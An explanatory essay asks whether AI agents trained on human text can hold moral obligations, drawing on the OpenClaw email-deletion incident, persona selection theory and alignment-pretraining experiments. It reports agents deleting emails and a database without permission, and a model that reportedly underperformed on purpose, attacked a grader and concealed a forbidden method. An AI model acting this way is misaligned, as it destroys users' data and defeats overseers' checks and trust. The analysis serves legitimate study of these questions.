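# Whether artificial agents trained on human data can acquire human moral obligations and responsibility

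## What the question asks, and the ideas it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, learn mostly from text that people wrote. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that such a system takes on human ideals along with human language, which this report calls the inheritance argument. They also think it might come to have moral obligations of its own and be responsible for what it does. Others reply that a program can reproduce everything a responsible person would say and still have no moral obligations. The dispute is partly about moral philosophy and partly about what models learn, and since AI agents began doing real work, people have also argued about actual cases.

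One of them dates from February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to go through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for her approval. It trashed and archived hundreds of emails without asking, and she could not stop it from her phone. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue then asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," it replied. It called the deletions wrong, told Yue she was right to be upset, reported that it had written a new rule into its memory, apologized, and said it would not happen again.

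The agent's messages describe a wrong done to a person, while *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes a malfunction. Nolan (2025) reported a similar case in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, in which an agent from the company Replit apologised for "a catastrophic failure on my part".

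Strictly speaking, Yue had given an instruction, and her agent promised nothing until its last line. What would have to be true for it to have owed her anything, before that line or after it? A person who wrote those messages would be conceding that he knew the rule, that he acted against it, that it bound him, and that he was to blame. For the agent even the first of these is shaky. Yue explained, in posts that Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes, that her inbox was so big that the software had to condense the conversation, and that her original instruction got lost on the way. So the rule was probably missing from the text the model was working on when it deleted the emails. Her question afterwards restated it, and "Yes, I remember" may reflect nothing more than that. (Yue had not worked out the whole cause. She had removed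 every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand, and thought she might have missed something.)

### How a language model comes to write like a person

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict human-written text. It receives a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to reduce

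$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gave it. The sum shrinks when the model gives high probability to what the writer in fact wrote. Over trillions of tokens this rewards picking up grammar and facts, and also the ways people talk about right and wrong. After an accusation, people deny, make excuses or apologise, and a good predictor has to register which of these suits the circumstances. It has to do the same for threats and swindles. A model fresh from pretraining will continue a ransom note as readily as a sermon.

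Post-training narrows this down. Developers train the model further on example conversations, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and in some cases on written principles. They also reward it for finishing tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests. The result is usually a helpful, courteous assistant persona, where a persona is a character with stable traits that the model can simulate.

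To emulate a person is to produce the behaviour a person would produce, by whatever internal means. Pretraining trains a model to emulate people in a fairly literal sense, though the people are writers and the behaviour is their text. Post-training fits the description less well, because raters reward what they approve of, which is not always what people do, and training against a test suite reinforces working code whether or not it resembles anything a person would write.

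An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The software gives the model its instructions and the history so far. The model's output may include a request to use a tool, such as one that deletes an email, and the software carries out the request and adds the result to the history. The model's parameters do not normally change during use, so it can work only from those parameters and the text in its context window, which is limited in length. When a long job fills the window, OpenClaw replaces the older text with a summary. This is the compaction that Yue blamed. The agent's "memory" is mostly notes that the software stores and adds back to the context later.

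An agent that emulates a person's words may lack the abilities those words assume. A chatbot can say "I'll remind you tomorrow" as a person would, but without a scheduler it does not run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "empty commitment" for a promise that nothing in the agent's tools or set-up can carry out. The researchers gave models 293 requests for things such as reminders and callbacks. With no tools and no information about their set-up, four smallish models promised to do what they couldn't, or claimed to have already done it, in 45.9% of their responses. The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though it also did the grading. The researchers wrote about half the requests from templates, so these rates are weak evidence of how often empty commitments occur in ordinary use. The promise to Yue was not obviously empty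 in this sense, since the agent said it had written the rule down. It could keep that promise only if the software later loaded the note and the model followed it.

### Norms, ideals and obligations

A norm is a standard of conduct in some group. Descriptive norms are what people commonly do, and injunctive norms are what people think ought to be done. The two can differ. For example, most drivers on a road may break a speed limit that most of them support. Human text contains both kinds of norm, rarely labelled as one or the other. An ideal is a standard that people consider worth living by, whether or not they meet it.

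A moral obligation is a requirement that binds an agent itself, unlike a standard that others use to judge what the agent produces. A moral agent is a being that can have such obligations and act on moral reasons. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent, an ordinary adult is both, and a hammer is neither.

Promises show what is peculiar about obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that nobody has to make a promise, but whoever makes one must keep it, and owes this to the person who received it, not to people in general. Hume thought it mysterious that an act of will could create a duty, and compared it to transubstantiation. Philosophers who believe in normative powers answer that people do have the power to bind themselves. Joseph Raz grounds this power in the value of having it, since promising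 lets people shape their lives and work with others. Conventionalists start instead from the social practice of promising. In one version, a promise is like a home run, which exists only within the rules of baseball. An earlier edition of the entry recounts John Rawls's statement of the central rule, that whoever says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless some excuse applies. Rawls added that a promise must be voluntary and deliberate.

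So on both accounts, words alone don't create an obligation. Someone who thinks Yue's agent bound itself by writing "It won't happen again" has to explain, on Raz's view, how the agent benefits from being able to bind itself, and on Rawls's view, in what sense it wrote the line voluntarily.

Some evidence also suggests that models learn the words of promising more reliably than its structure. A promise is owed to a particular person, so only that person can release the promisor. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), a study of agents in a scripted workplace chat, found that smaller models continued to keep promises after the person they had promised released them. Larger models, and those that reason at length before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them they could.

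"An AI's obligations" can mean three things. It can mean the duties of the people who make or run the system, such as a duty to ensure that a safety instruction survives compaction. It can mean a standard for judging output, as when someone says an email agent ought to wait for approval. A thermometer ought to read 100 degrees in boiling water at sea level in this sense, and nobody thinks a faulty one has behaved badly. It can also mean duties that the system itself has, and the inheritance argument depends on this third meaning. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes AI as an object, a tool that people make and use, from AI as a subject, where the ethics is for the system itself. He puts both machine ethics and artificial moral agency on the subject side, but the two should be kept separate because an engineer can build a standard into a machine without giving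 the machine a duty.

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor made a finer division, into four kinds of agent. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose use has moral consequences. An implicit ethical agent is one whose designers built it to avoid bad outcomes, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to decide what to do. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements, can justify them, and has the consciousness, intentionality and free will we ordinarily attribute to adult humans. Only full ethical agents clearly have obligations of their own. An AI agent that can write a good paragraph on why it should have waited for approval looks at least like an explicit ethical agent, and much of the disagreement is over whether it is one or only emulates one.

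### Kinds of responsibility

A storm can be causally responsible for a fallen tree without being to blame for it. Legal responsibility is liability before a court or tribunal, and it can fall on a party who did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for damage that an employee caused. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned legal responsibility. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested to Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that travellers could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline did not allow. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a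 remarkable submission". The ruling settled who had to pay, but the tribunal was not asked to decide whether a chatbot could ever do wrong in the moral sense.

In 2011, the philosopher David Shoemaker distinguished three kinds of moral responsibility. An act is *attributable* to an agent when it shows what the agent is like, as a spiteful remark shows spite. An agent is *answerable* for an act when others can properly ask the agent for its reasons and expect a justification. An agent is *accountable* when others can appropriately blame it, sanction it or demand redress. If a four-year-old pinches her baby brother out of jealousy, the act is attributable to her because it shows her jealousy, but she can offer little justification, and serious blame would be out of place.

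If Yue's rule did vanish in compaction, the deletions are weak evidence of how her agent is disposed to treat a user's wishes, so attributability is doubtful. The agent gave an account of itself when she asked, but the messages that The Daily Star quotes read like the confession of someone who knew the rule and broke it. They omit the compaction, which makes them a poor explanation of the deletions. Yue took the blame herself, calling what happened a "rookie mistake."

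### Four claims, and what could support each

The question contains four claims: that a system learns human norms, that it acts on them, that it is obligated to follow them, and that it is responsible when it breaks them. Ordinary human cases show that each of the first three can be true without the next.

Someone can learn a norm without acting on it. An embezzling accountant, for example, has to know the norms of bookkeeping fairly well to get around them. To find out whether a model has learned a norm, researchers can vary its training text and see what changes, test its moral judgements, or compare its answers with surveys of what different groups think. The surveys matter because people disagree, and the "human norms" a model learns may be those of some people more than others.

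A two-year-old whose parents have taught her to share will often hand over a toy. She acts on the norm, yet few people would say that she has a duty to share, or that she wrongs her friend when she refuses. We can find out whether a system acts on norms by watching what it does, preferably when doing the right thing means giving something up. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) did this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told pairs of identical models how a previous round had gone, let each decide whether to apologise, showed both the result, and asked for the next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after rounds in which its opponent had exploited it, then went on defecting even when the opponent cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8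 apologised even after rounds in which both sides had cooperated. The researchers had made up the earlier rounds, so the models were apologising for moves they had never chosen. Ufeoshi and colleagues draw no conclusion about sincerity, but the models' words still did not match their moves.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result on a larger scale in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. Across six games, nine models departed from a publicly announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. The experimenters had assigned the announcements, and an announcement that somebody else makes in your name is not a promise in the sense that creates a duty. The figure is therefore evidence about whether models act on a norm of sticking to announced plans, but it cannot show that they broke an obligation. Even a perfect record would establish only moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable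 outputs. Moral competence means giving them because of the morally relevant considerations, which a count of moves does not show.

A nurse has a duty to give her patient the right drug. If she gives the wrong one because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial, and she could not have known, she has failed in her duty but is not to blame. Some philosophers would say that her duty was only to take reasonable care, in which case she fulfilled it. An agent whose software has silently dropped an instruction is in a somewhat similar position, if the instruction could bind it at all.

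Whether an artificial agent trained on human data could acquire moral obligations is mainly a philosophical question about what obligation requires. Experiments can help answer it, but only after an argument has established which features of a system are relevant. An agent that often failed to act on moral norms could still have obligations, since an obligation binds even a person who ignores it. To be responsible for breaching an obligation, an agent must have that obligation and usually also some control over the act and some awareness of what it is doing. Responsibility therefore depends partly on the details of the incident. Investigators can often establish from the logs whether an instruction was still in the context window when an agent acted, but they can't determine from the logs whether an agent that had the instruction would have deserved blame.

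## The argument that systems built to imitate people take on human ideals

People who expect AI systems to take on human ideals seldom write the inheritance argument out in steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. Developers pretrain language models to predict text that people wrote. (Empirical, and nobody disputes it.)
2. To predict that text well, a model has to learn the standards by which people praise, blame and excuse one another. (Empirical.)
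3. Post-training mostly selects and strengthens patterns that the model has already learned from human text. It builds little that is new. (Empirical, and disputed.)
4. The selected patterns include human ideals such as honesty, and these guide what the system does, even in situations unlike its training. (Empirical, and disputed.)
5. A system whose conduct an ideal guides in this way has that ideal. (Philosophical.)

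Therefore, AI systems that developers build in this way take on human ideals.

If having an ideal means only behaving in line with it, the last premise is true by definition, and the conclusion only repeats that these systems behave in certain ways. An argument for obligation and responsibility needs a stronger sense of having an ideal, in which the system holds itself to a standard such as honesty. Even that may not be enough, because people hold some ideals that put them under no obligation. A pianist, for example, may live by an ideal of daily practice without owing it to anyone.

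### From a one-in-ten chance to the expected outcome

In 2020, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked in *Alignment By Default* what would happen if deep learning kept improving with more data and computing power while researchers used whatever seemed to work. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.) He first asked whether a powerful enough unsupervised learner, a system that finds structure in unlabelled data, would learn human values. He thought it plausible that such systems would end up aligned without any special effort. He put the chance at only about 10%, but saw a case that this would work better than many purpose-built schemes, including some in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour.

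Some later writers are far more confident. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a forum post, argues that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they really prefer, which nobody could do ten years earlier. If so, arguments about AI risk from before about 2022 rest on a premise that no longer holds. This is a good reason to think that models learn human standards, but a weaker reason to think that they act on them, because an agent can understand what others want and still work against it, as a poker player does.

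In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, agarriga starts from how models behave. agarriga argues that models are not clever enough to hide scheming in their chain of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering) and that nobody has observed them scheming to take over the world, and asks why they would suddenly begin. One answer is that future models will be able to do things that present ones can't, so the absence of plots among systems too weak to carry one out is thin evidence about stronger systems.

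### The Cosmos Institute's version

The fullest recent defence is the Cosmos Institute's essay *Alignment By Default?*, which argues against an older picture of advanced AI. In the 2010s, researchers mostly imagined a machine that pursued a fixed objective with superhuman skill, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of one that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Bostrom also formulated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The institute accepts the thesis as a point of logic but considers it a poor guide to the systems that developers went on to build, which imitate human output and then learn from feedback.

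The main evidence for this argument is language. Someone who makes an excuse acknowledges a standard and explains why he fell short of it. To predict what follows "Sorry I'm late", a model therefore has to represent that lateness needs explaining. The institute argues that a model trained on enough text acquires a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer, and how help differs from harm. Post-training then selects within this prior. The institute does not claim that models deliberate about which goals are worth pursuing, and it expects only partial alignment by default.

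The institute suspects that a model cannot learn what sentences mean and stay indifferent to the norms of using them, because the meaning of words depends partly on how people use them. It describes a range from thin norms, such as responding to "please", to thick ones, such as what counts as fair, and suggests that the two may be continuous. This is the weakest step in the essay. A good con man knows when people extend trust and how they signal it, and he exploits that knowledge because he does not care about honesty. A defender could answer that the con man wants money, while a text predictor starts out with no wants that would set it against anyone. That seems right about pretraining, but post-training might add such wants.

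The institute concedes that models inherit human faults as well as human ideals. It discusses Mythos, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026 and whose documentation recorded some bad behaviour. Mythos apparently underperformed on purpose in one evaluation to look less suspicious. When another model rejected its coding work, it tried to attack the grader. In rare cases it reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The institute thinks this resembles a desperate professional taking shortcuts more than a machine with an alien goal. It cites Anthropic's finding that patterns of activity for emotions such as desperation, which come largely from pretraining, affect how models behave.

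If that is right, pretraining gives a model the repertoire of human conduct, including vices, and something else has to pick out the ideals. Developers do most of that selection. The institute cites a comparison from March 2026 in which models with only pretraining predicted people's real moves in repeated strategic games better than their post-trained versions did, by a ratio of nearly ten to one, though the post-trained models did better on games played once. People reciprocate and retaliate in repeated games, so predicting their moves is evidence that a model has learned descriptive norms, but little evidence about whether it has learned ideals.

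Human writing records vices as well as ideals, but even people who violate an ideal tend to acknowledge it. People who cheat rarely write in praise of cheating; they deny it or make excuses. A model that learns from a dishonest person's excuses therefore also learns that honesty is the standard, which gives post-training a definite ideal to select.

### How post-training might select a character

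Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a more exact account of the selection in *The Persona Selection Model*. They published it through Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and say that others had the idea before them.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to continue text. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. The same goes for a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum. Pretraining therefore leaves the model able to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and earlier AI systems.

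Developers then lay out the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model continues it by predicting what the Assistant would write. At first this Assistant is an unknown character, who might turn out to be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training supplies evidence about which. When developers train the model to give output $y$ in response to input $x$, any hypothesis $h$ about the Assistant that made $y$ likely gains weight, and hypotheses that made it unlikely lose weight. This works roughly like Bayes' rule:

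$$p(h \mid x, y) \propto p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h).$$

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the model initially assigns a 90% probability that the Assistant is a careful programmer, 9% that it is a careless one, and 1% that it is a saboteur. A careful programmer leaves an unrequested security hole in one program in a thousand, a careless one in one in ten, and a saboteur in one in two. After a single training example with such a hole, the probability of a saboteur rises to about 34%, though a careless programmer is still the likeliest explanation at 60%. After ten such examples, a saboteur is almost certain. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why models trained only to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people.

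Post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the text in the context window can shift it further. If a user pastes in a long series of sample exchanges in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests, the model gets strong evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything. For this reason, *The Persona Selection Model* does not claim that the Assistant is a single, coherent character or that the model always stays in character. This makes it harder to say that a system has taken on an ideal. People's honesty also varies with the company they are in, but a few pages of sample dialogue do not usually make an honest person dishonest.

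The confession by Summer Yue's email agent fits this account well. Yue had accused a model that simulates a conscientious assistant, and a conscientious assistant who had deleted someone's emails would admit it and promise to do better.

Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs or values to a language model, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, the character it plays, just as a reader can sensibly say that David, a fictional character, wants a job. The statement "the Assistant values honesty" is therefore useful for predicting output. That usefulness does not by itself make the statement true in the way it would be true of a person, since there is no real David who wants anything. The Assistant also differs from David because a fictional character cannot act on real people, whereas an AI agent can delete their emails.

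### Whether any agency lies outside the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the system would still surprise developers who knew everything about the Assistant's character. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences, and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. They set out several possibilities for where agency might lie.

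On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral engine and the Assistant is like a person inside a simulation that the engine runs. Any goals belong to the Assistant. On the "masked shoggoth" view, at the other extreme, the model is like a tentacled monster with inscrutable goals of its own, and it plays the Assistant only because doing so serves those goals. Other possibilities include a human-like actor who plays the Assistant, perhaps unfaithfully, and a story in which a helpful Assistant goes bad without ever intending to.

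One intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to play. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and to switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would truthfully say that he does not know, so the system would mislead its users although neither persona lied. The inheritance argument needs the system to act on an ideal of honesty, and that does not follow even if every persona is honest.

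Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect the character to explain most of what a system does. Post-training may add little that is fundamentally new, and reusing personas is an easy way for a model to fit the training, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses in different animals. However, neural networks have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning (training by reward) without human games, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without a persona. Present models also show hints of something beyond pure prediction. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a user's text about a coin toss, it favours the result that would give the Assistant a task the Assistant prefers. The same model did not do this before post-training.

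The authors expect that much more post-training will give non-persona agency more chance to develop. Post-training grew a great deal during 2025, and they had not noticed their model becoming a worse guide in that time, but they describe this as an impression, not a measurement.

### Whether a system would keep what it inherited

None of this explains why a system should count as having a value rather than just producing the outputs of someone who has it. The philosopher Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, offers a reason based on functionalism, the theory that a state is a belief or a desire because of the part it plays in a system, not because of what the system is made of. On this theory, an AI system values things if it has states that do everything valuing does in a person.

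Sekatskaya describes two routes by which human morality could enter such a system. In Pattern Absorption, the system picks up the moral regularities in human-written data. In Architectural Instillation, developers put values in deliberately, for example by having a model criticise and revise its own answers against written principles, or by rewarding answers that people prefer. External filters that block a model's output belong to neither route, because they do not change its character. She does not think forced instillation would last, since a system that responds to reasons may treat imposed rules as constraints rather than as its own values.

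She compares the result with the human moral sense, which on an evolutionary view arose because small groups of primates had to cooperate and raise children. People cannot quickly rewire their brains to remove this sense, but an advanced AI system that controlled the servers it ran on could rewrite its own parameters. Keeping its inherited concern for people would then be a continuing choice, and it is unclear why the system would make it.

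Sekatskaya answers with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop you from caring about babies, with no bad consequences for you. People who care about babies would refuse it, even for a reward, because they judge the pill by the values they have now. She argues that an AI system could refuse its own version of the pill in the same way, if it is a free agent and identifies with its moral sense as part of a stable personality. She adds that people would have to recognise it as an agent with rights.

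The pill example shows why anyone who has a value has a reason to protect it, whatever that value is. A machine that cared only about paperclips would refuse a pill that made it kind, for the same reason. So the thought experiment shows that a self-modifying system would tend to keep the values it already decides by, but not that those values would be human. People also don't always protect their values. Some take jobs that they expect to harden them, and some drink to quiet a bad conscience. A system that learned from the whole range of human behavior might well have learned this too.

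### Imitating a trait and having it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would be catastrophic for humanity, reject the idea that an AI takes on human ideals by learning to imitate people. In *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk. *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, on the same site, extends the example to an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a particular bar. Language models face a similar task, because training rewards them for predicting the next word of a particular writer, never for playing an average person. To predict everyone in the bar, the actress needs abilities that none of the drinkers has, and she can stay sober throughout.

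Whether imitating a trait amounts to having it depends on the trait. Being drunk involves alcohol in the blood, so slurred speech alone does not make someone drunk. But a machine that imitates someone doing long division, and gets the right answers to new problems, is doing long division. Having an ideal seems to fall somewhere in between. It is partly a disposition to act in certain ways and to give up other things for the sake of the ideal, which a good enough imitation would share. It may also involve caring about the ideal, and philosophers disagree over whether caring is anything more than a complicated disposition. A functionalist such as Sekatskaya would say that it is not, and would conclude that a complete imitation, in internal workings as well as behavior, has the trait. She would not count matching outputs alone as enough.

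The actress also has a life outside the bar and her own reasons for learning the part. Nothing in next-word prediction obviously gives a model anything comparable, and on the operating system view there is no actress. This makes a hidden alien motive less likely, but it gives the inheritance argument only limited support, because if nobody stands behind the performance, perhaps nobody has the ideals in it. In its short summary of *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic describes the Assistant as pure roleplay before post-training and adds that the same basic picture holds afterwards. A critic can therefore ask when, if ever, the Assistant goes from playing a character with human ideals to having those ideals.

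The Cosmos Institute considers a similar objection, that an actor who can play both a saint and a villain is not thereby a saint. It replies that a simulator trained on the whole range of human moral life has internalised the structure that makes post-training work. This explains why developers can get saintly behaviour so easily from a model, but not why the model, and not just its output, would be subject to the norms it reproduces.

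Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument is that an AI system would not respond to moral lessons as a child does, because it has a different architecture and origin. Children who hear about the golden rule respond with a human brain, which already disposes them to both kindness and cruelty. In their view, the Soviet attempt to produce a selfless New Man failed because those dispositions reasserted themselves. A defender can reply that the inheritance argument does not require a model to react to moral lessons as a child would, because the text it is trained on already records in enormous detail how people react. But a child feels sorry for a crying friend long before reading about sympathy, whereas a model gets the writing without the feeling that prompted it. Whether this matters depends on how much of the feeling's effect on conduct shows up in the writing.

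Both sides can also claim the same misbehaviour as evidence, because "it failed as a person might" is too loose a description to settle such cases. Yudkowsky and Soares cite ChatGPT's apparent enthusiasm for leading mentally unwell people deeper into psychosis as a sign of values unlike ours. The Cosmos Institute counts sycophancy among familiar human distortions, and some people do flatter others. Yet one reader of *The Persona Selection Model* doubts that anything in the training text resembles the parasitic character of some conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and suspects that the model learned to maximise engagement during post-training.

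### Ideals beyond the human range

Some critics accept the persona selection model for present systems but think it gives no guide to superhuman ones. The only superhuman minds in the training text are fictional ones written by humans. To build a system that far exceeds human ability, developers would presumably use large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming and mathematics, which would create abilities that no persona in the text had. The system would then have to apply its ideals in situations with no human example, after developing through a process quite unlike the way people grow and reflect.

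People have worked out a good deal about what undermines consent, such as threats, lies and drunkenness. But they have no experience with an adviser who can work out in advance exactly which wording will make a given patient say yes. Human writing supports several answers to whether the patient has consented if the adviser uses that wording and every word of it is true. A system that extended the ideal of consent in one of these directions would not be misreading its training data, but it might still reach a conclusion that most people would find appalling.

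The ideal may also change before a system gets that far. A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development in which training for long tasks gradually distorts an honest assistant's identity. The system still uses the word "honest", but comes to see convenient phrasing as consistent with honesty and later accepts lying when a task requires it, much as happens to people in sales. On this account, training alters the existing persona rather than replacing it with another, until it may no longer resemble anybody in the pretraining text.

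Defenders reply that people who enhanced their own intelligence would face the same difficulty, since they have no superhuman role models either, so the problem is not unique to machines. They add that character traits might persist through gradual training, especially if developers keep mixing in examples that reinforce them. Both replies are reasonable, but neither gives much assurance, since the first implies only that enhancing human intelligence is dangerous too. The objection, however, applies only to systems far more capable than people. A system with roughly human abilities could take on human ideals, and perhaps acquire obligations, even if nobody could predict what its successors would make of those ideals.

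### What an experiment could check

The Cosmos Institute names two results that would refute its view. The first is that base models, which have had only pretraining, show no greater tendency towards human behaviour under some prompts than under others. This test does little to distinguish the two sides, since Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a good predictor to respond to how a prompt frames the situation. The second is that post-training could align an agent just as easily if its training had included no human language, demonstrations or feedback. That result would be informative, but it is hard to say what aligning such an agent would involve. A more practical test holds post-training constant and varies the pretraining. The institute expects richer pretraining alone to improve behaviour somewhat, whereas on the rival view improvements should depend on the work developers put into post-training.

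Under the persona selection model, training a model on a narrow set of examples should make it generally more like the sort of character who would have produced them. Training on insecure code did make models malicious, but one commenter objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. In that case, the authors could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs. One of the authors replied that the training examples looked egregious or malicious, unlike ordinary mistakes. The commenter disagreed, saying that plenty of uneducated developers write code like that.

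With the invented numbers above, if a careless programmer were as likely as a saboteur to produce each example, carelessness would stay nine times as probable as sabotage no matter how many examples the model saw. The model's prediction therefore depends on facts about the pretraining text that researchers can estimate beforehand. Stating surprising predictions before running the experiment, as the commenter proposes, would answer the objection.

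Researchers could also look inside the models. Marks and colleagues expect that when the Assistant deceives someone, the model represents this much as it represents deceit by people in its training text. If researchers found systems that reliably misled users while those representations stayed inactive, the router or something stranger would become more plausible, and the Assistant's character would be a less complete guide to the system's conduct.

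Researchers could test whether long reinforcement learning gradually distorts a model's ideals by saving copies of the model at intervals and giving each copy the same borderline cases of honesty, along with tasks in which a small lie would help. They would need to fix the scoring in advance and compare what each copy says about honesty with what it does. A steady drift towards whatever finishes the task would support the critics. Stable answers and conduct through a large increase in ability would count against them, at least within the range of ability tested.

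## Training experiments: what human text passes on to a model

Ideally, a researcher would test how human text affects a model's conduct by training the same model twice and changing only the text. This would be far too expensive for a large commercial model but is affordable for a small one. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. Each run still took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

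### Changing what a model reads about AI

The researchers trained a baseline model on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a final stage of pretraining called midtraining. For a second model, they removed most documents about AI or about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the web text. They trained two more models on all of the baseline's data plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems misbehaving when they faced a high-stakes decision, and the other's showed them behaving well. Both sets explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. Other language models wrote these documents in styles such as news articles, research papers and film plots.

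Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. One question asks the model to imagine designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values while it appears to follow the specification. The misaligned answer always offers something useful for almost any goal, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the questions drawn from articles, but not those in 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks, so the textbook questions could show whether an effect extended to new scenarios.

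On the article questions, the baseline chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time. Removing text about AI reduced this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%. Only the good examples carried over to the textbook questions, which posed new scenarios. The baseline's rate on these was 40%. Removing text about AI reduced it to 22%, adding the good examples reduced it to 6%, and adding the bad examples left it at 40%.

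These results support the inheritance argument only in part. The models did pick up standards of conduct from text, but human writing about AI made their answers worse, and the text that improved them most was written by machines. Both the baseline and the filtered model were trained on plenty of human writing about honesty and loyalty. When the prompt identified the baseline as an AI, its answers apparently reflected what people expect of AI systems. Someone can read a great deal about honesty and still expect an AI to lie. In the same way, a model can learn a human ideal without applying it to the character it plays.

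Two collections of stories used in midtraining did much worse than the direct documents, although people pass on ideals largely through stories. One collection put kindly AI systems into old novels, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a steadfast AI companion. The other followed a virtuous entity, identified only by a special marker, whose conduct illustrated a list of principles. Telling the model that it was the marked entity brought its misalignment rate below the baseline's, which the researchers take as some evidence that a disposition can attach to a character other than the AI assistant. But they had also filtered that model's other training text, which lowers the rate by itself.

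Tice and colleagues suggest that too much of each story is plot and scenery, or that a model this small cannot apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision. They also acknowledge that the direct documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test questions, which would weaken the main result too. The textbook questions partly address this concern, but they pose much the same kind of dilemma.

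The good documents had a small effect on the models' character in general. They lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a personality test, but made little difference to broad traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness.

### How much survives post-training

The researchers post-trained every model in the same way, on about two million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the article questions before and after post-training, when the prompt told the model it was an AI.

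| What the model read about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (baseline) | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Good examples added in midtraining only | 6.0 | 20.2 |
| Good examples added in the last 1% of pretraining | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 |
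| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67.2 | 46.8 |
| Bad examples added in the last 1% of pretraining | 73.5 | 47.5 |

Post-training narrowed the gap between the baseline and the model with good examples throughout from 35.5 points to 28.6, so about four-fifths of it remained. Under other system prompts, between 60% and 75% remained.

A model that read the bad examples throughout pretraining behaved better than the baseline after post-training, whereas models that read them only near the end stayed worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to target, but they don't claim to have explained the result. If they are right, reading about misconduct may help a model learn later what to avoid, rather than simply teaching it to copy what it reads.

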